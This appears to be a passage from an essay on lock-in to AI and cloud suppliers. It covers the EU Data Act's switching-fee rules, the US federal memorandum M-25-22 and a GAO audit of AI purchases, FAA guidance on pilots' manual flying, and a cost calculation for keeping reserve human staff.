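The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, puts most of the duties on the supplier. Article 25 lets a cloud customer leave with no more than two months' notice, and the provider must normally complete the move within 30 days after the notice period. Article 29, reproduced in Prighter's *Switching between data processing services*, limits switching charges to the provider's direct costs until January 12, 2027, and bans them from that date.

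Customers will still have other costs. *EU cloud switching fees end in January* (Nordqvist, 2026) lists ordinary service fees, charges for moving data between two clouds used in parallel, and the customer's own migration work. Suppose a company has 100 terabytes to move, and its provider would once have charged 5 cents a gigabyte to release the data, or $5,000 in total. If rebuilding the company's applications also takes $60,000 worth of engineers' time, abolishing the fee cuts the total cost of switching by about 8 per cent.

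The Act also allows penalties for ending a contract early, though DLA Piper (2025) notes that it is unclear which penalties are permissible. These penalties could matter more than the switching fee. Taylor Wessing explains that some customers commit to two or three years in return for a discount. If a company pays $100,000 a year on a three-year contract and leaves after the first year, a penalty equal to the remaining fees would be $200,000.

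The Dutch competition regulator, the ACM, supervises most of the Act. *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says* (Rijo, 2026) describes the ACM's draft guidance, which includes 28 questions for providers to ask about their contracts. The consultation closed on November 6. The guidance is not binding. In it, the ACM interprets the Act as protecting customers who use a service specifically for its shared computing capacity, so a company that pays for an AI model's answers rather than for computing power might have to argue that the Act protects it.

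The rules may also change. The European Commission has proposed amending the Data Act to reduce businesses' costs, as part of a package that *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) summarises. Berjon was still addressing the negotiators in late September 2026, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*.

Taylor Wessing reports that some providers dropped their exit fees well before the deadline, which is some evidence that the Data Act has had an effect. But lower fees matter only if the old fees were stopping customers from leaving. Comparing how many customers switch before and after January 2027 would help to settle this. The ACM says the three largest providers serve about 75 per cent of the market. A fall in that share would be another sign of an effect, though it could have other causes.

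### How US agencies should buy AI

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), memorandum M-25-22 from the White House budget office, tells federal agencies to include contract terms that keep the cost of changing AI suppliers from becoming prohibitive. It suggests requiring a supplier to pass on its knowledge, let the agency move its data and models elsewhere, and give the agency rights to code produced under the contract. It says agencies should look for supplier lock-in as early as the product demonstration and, where practicable, set "sunset criteria", which are conditions for reconsidering whether to keep using a system.

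The memorandum applies to contracts whose solicitations were issued at least 180 days after April 3, 2025, and to later renewals of older contracts. It excludes intelligence agencies and national security systems, so it would not have covered Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks. It also excludes common commercial products with some AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text.

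Agencies mostly have to check their own compliance. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at four agencies, but the contracts it analysed dated from September 2018 to February 2025, before memorandum M-25-22. The audit therefore shows the problems that the memorandum should address, but not whether the memorandum has reduced them.

One team at the federal disaster agency, FEMA, could not share its AI system's damage assessments with other federal and state partners because it had not obtained the necessary data rights when it awarded the contract. Another FEMA team used an existing contract to save time, so it could not require the supplier to test the system after the purchase. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, bought maintenance software that came with a chatbot it had not asked for. An agency that starts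 to rely on such a feature could take on an operating commitment without having decided to buy AI.

GAO also found that none of the four agencies was systematically recording what it learned from these purchases, so one agency could repeat a mistake another had already made. All four agreed to start recording these lessons.

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes GSA's own contract clause for AI, in effect since October 19, 2026. The clause lets the government suspend its use of a language model at any time. If the government ends a contract because of the supplier's failure, the supplier is liable for the cost of removing the system only up to 25 per cent of the order's value. On a $2 million order, a removal costing $800,000 would leave the government to pay at least $300,000. The right to suspend is also of little practical use to an agency that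 has no other way to do the work.

Low introductory prices could weaken these protections. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) compares today's AI offers with "free" upgrades that technology companies gave the government in the early 2020s, and warns that such offers are not really free. M-25-22 encourages agencies to favour suppliers that avoid minimum spending requirements and bundled deals, but an agency with a tight budget may still find a free trial hard to refuse.

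### Pilots who still fly by hand

US aviation authorities have worried about pilots' manual skills for much longer. The first of 18 recommendations in a working group's report, *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, was to maintain and improve pilots' knowledge and skills for manual flying. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued alerts in 2013 and 2017. According to Informa Markets, both pointed out that continuous use of automation does not reinforce these skills.

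The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) is guidance for airlines, charter operators and training centres. In *AC 120-123*, on a pilots' forum, bLizZuE quotes its advice that pilots should at least periodically fly entire departures and arrivals by hand, and potentially whole flights. They should also practise with different systems switched off. The autopilot steers, the autothrottle controls engine power, and the flight director shows the pilot where to steer. A pilot who turns off only the autopilot and follows the flight director practises steering, but gets less practice at working out where the aircraft should go.

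Airlines do not have to follow this advice. AVweb's *FAA Urges More Stick Time For Airline, Charter Pilots* said the draft "isn't prescriptive". Some manual training is compulsory, including recovery from a stall, and inspectors can check whether pilots have done it. But a pilot can complete that training and still leave the autopilot on for most of every ordinary flight.

The working group noted that investigators of several later accidents had found weaknesses like those in its report. This is good evidence that the problem exists, but it does not show that the guidance works. Showing that would require a comparison of pilots' manual skills at airlines that adopted the guidance and airlines that did not, and none seems to be public. The studies of doctors who used AI in colonoscopies can't answer the question either, because they did not test a practice requirement.

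New automation could increase pilots' need for deliberate practice. In October 2026 the FAA proposed criteria for an Embraer jet's automated takeoff system, which is billed as the first for commercial passenger jets (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System*). Pilots now practise takeoffs during their normal work. If the system comes into regular use, airlines will have to schedule some of that practice.

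### No rule for strategic direction

| Rule | Force in December 2026 | Who checks | Kind of lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Binding on financial firms | Financial regulators | Supplier |
| Data Act | Binding on cloud providers | National regulators, such as the ACM | Supplier |
| M-25-22 | An instruction to most federal agencies | Mainly the agencies, with some audits by GAO | Supplier |
| *Flightpath Management* | A recommendation to airlines | Nobody, beyond the compulsory training | Method |

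None of the four rules covers course lock-in. DORA may even favour the present course, because an exit succeeds if the business carries on as before. If the insurer had dropped its complicated policies, it could pass every exit test by moving the simple ones to a second AI supplier, and still be unable to sell complicated ones. If the second supplier had enough capacity, the insurer could also pass without employing anyone who can judge a difficult claim.

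The sunset criteria in M-25-22 come closest to a rule about direction, since they include a change in the agency's needs. But they apply to the decision whether to keep a particular AI system, and an agency could replace that system without changing anything it had built around it.

A rule that went further would be hard to write. An inspector can time a move from one supplier to another because everyone agrees on what has to keep working. There is no such agreement about which future strategies an insurer should keep open, and a regulator that chose them would be running part of the company. A regulator could more easily require the board to list the kinds of business that its operations can no longer support. The list would not preserve any options, but the board would learn sooner that it had lost one.

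### What a reserve costs

The main objection to all these rules is that spare capacity is expensive. Suppose the insurer keeps ten claims handlers in reserve at $60,000 a year each, and they would save it $6 million if it suddenly had to leave its AI supplier. The reserve pays for itself if:

chance of a forced exit each year > yearly cost of the reserve / loss it would prevent

This gives $600,000 / $6 million, or 10 per cent. If the real chance is 2 per cent, the reserve saves $120,000 in an average year and costs five times as much. A competitor without a reserve has about an 82 per cent chance of getting through ten years without needing one. Meanwhile, it can charge less, and its managers will look more efficient.

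A rule that binds every insurer in a market removes this disadvantage, which is a good argument for making such rules compulsory. The rule doesn't help against competitors it doesn't cover, and it doesn't make a wasteful reserve useful. The argument for a rule is strongest when other people would bear much of the loss. If a bank's payment system stops, shops and employees suffer as well as the bank, so the reserve may be worth more to the public than to the bank's owners. It therefore makes sense for DORA to limit its exit rule to important functions.

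Even then, reserves that look adequate for each firm may be too small in total. If a hundred firms name the same second supplier in their exit plans, each can pass its own test, but the supplier may not be able to take them all on at once. Regulators can see this only by comparing plans, which requires a lot of reporting that banks dislike. During preparations for DORA, the banking association AFME said its members saw little benefit in 16 extra data fields that regulators had proposed for the register of suppliers.

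A firm can also lose by staying easy to move. If it uses only features that every cloud provider offers, it gives up whatever its own provider does better. Hannes Snellman's *Switching between data processing services* makes clear that the Data Act does not prevent providers from competing on such features. Customers therefore still have to choose between better tools and an easier exit. Ghemawat's argument that lasting advantages depend on commitment applies here, though more to a system that sets a firm apart than to one that every competitor can rent. A firm that signs a three-year contract for a large discount may also have made a good bargain.

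Firms can reduce the cost of a reserve by giving it useful work. Reserve claims handlers need regular practice anyway. If the insurer's ten handlers spent that time on difficult claims and prevented $200,000 of mistakes a year, the net cost of the reserve would fall to $400,000. The reserve would then pay for itself if the yearly chance of a forced exit were about 7 per cent, rather than 10 per cent.
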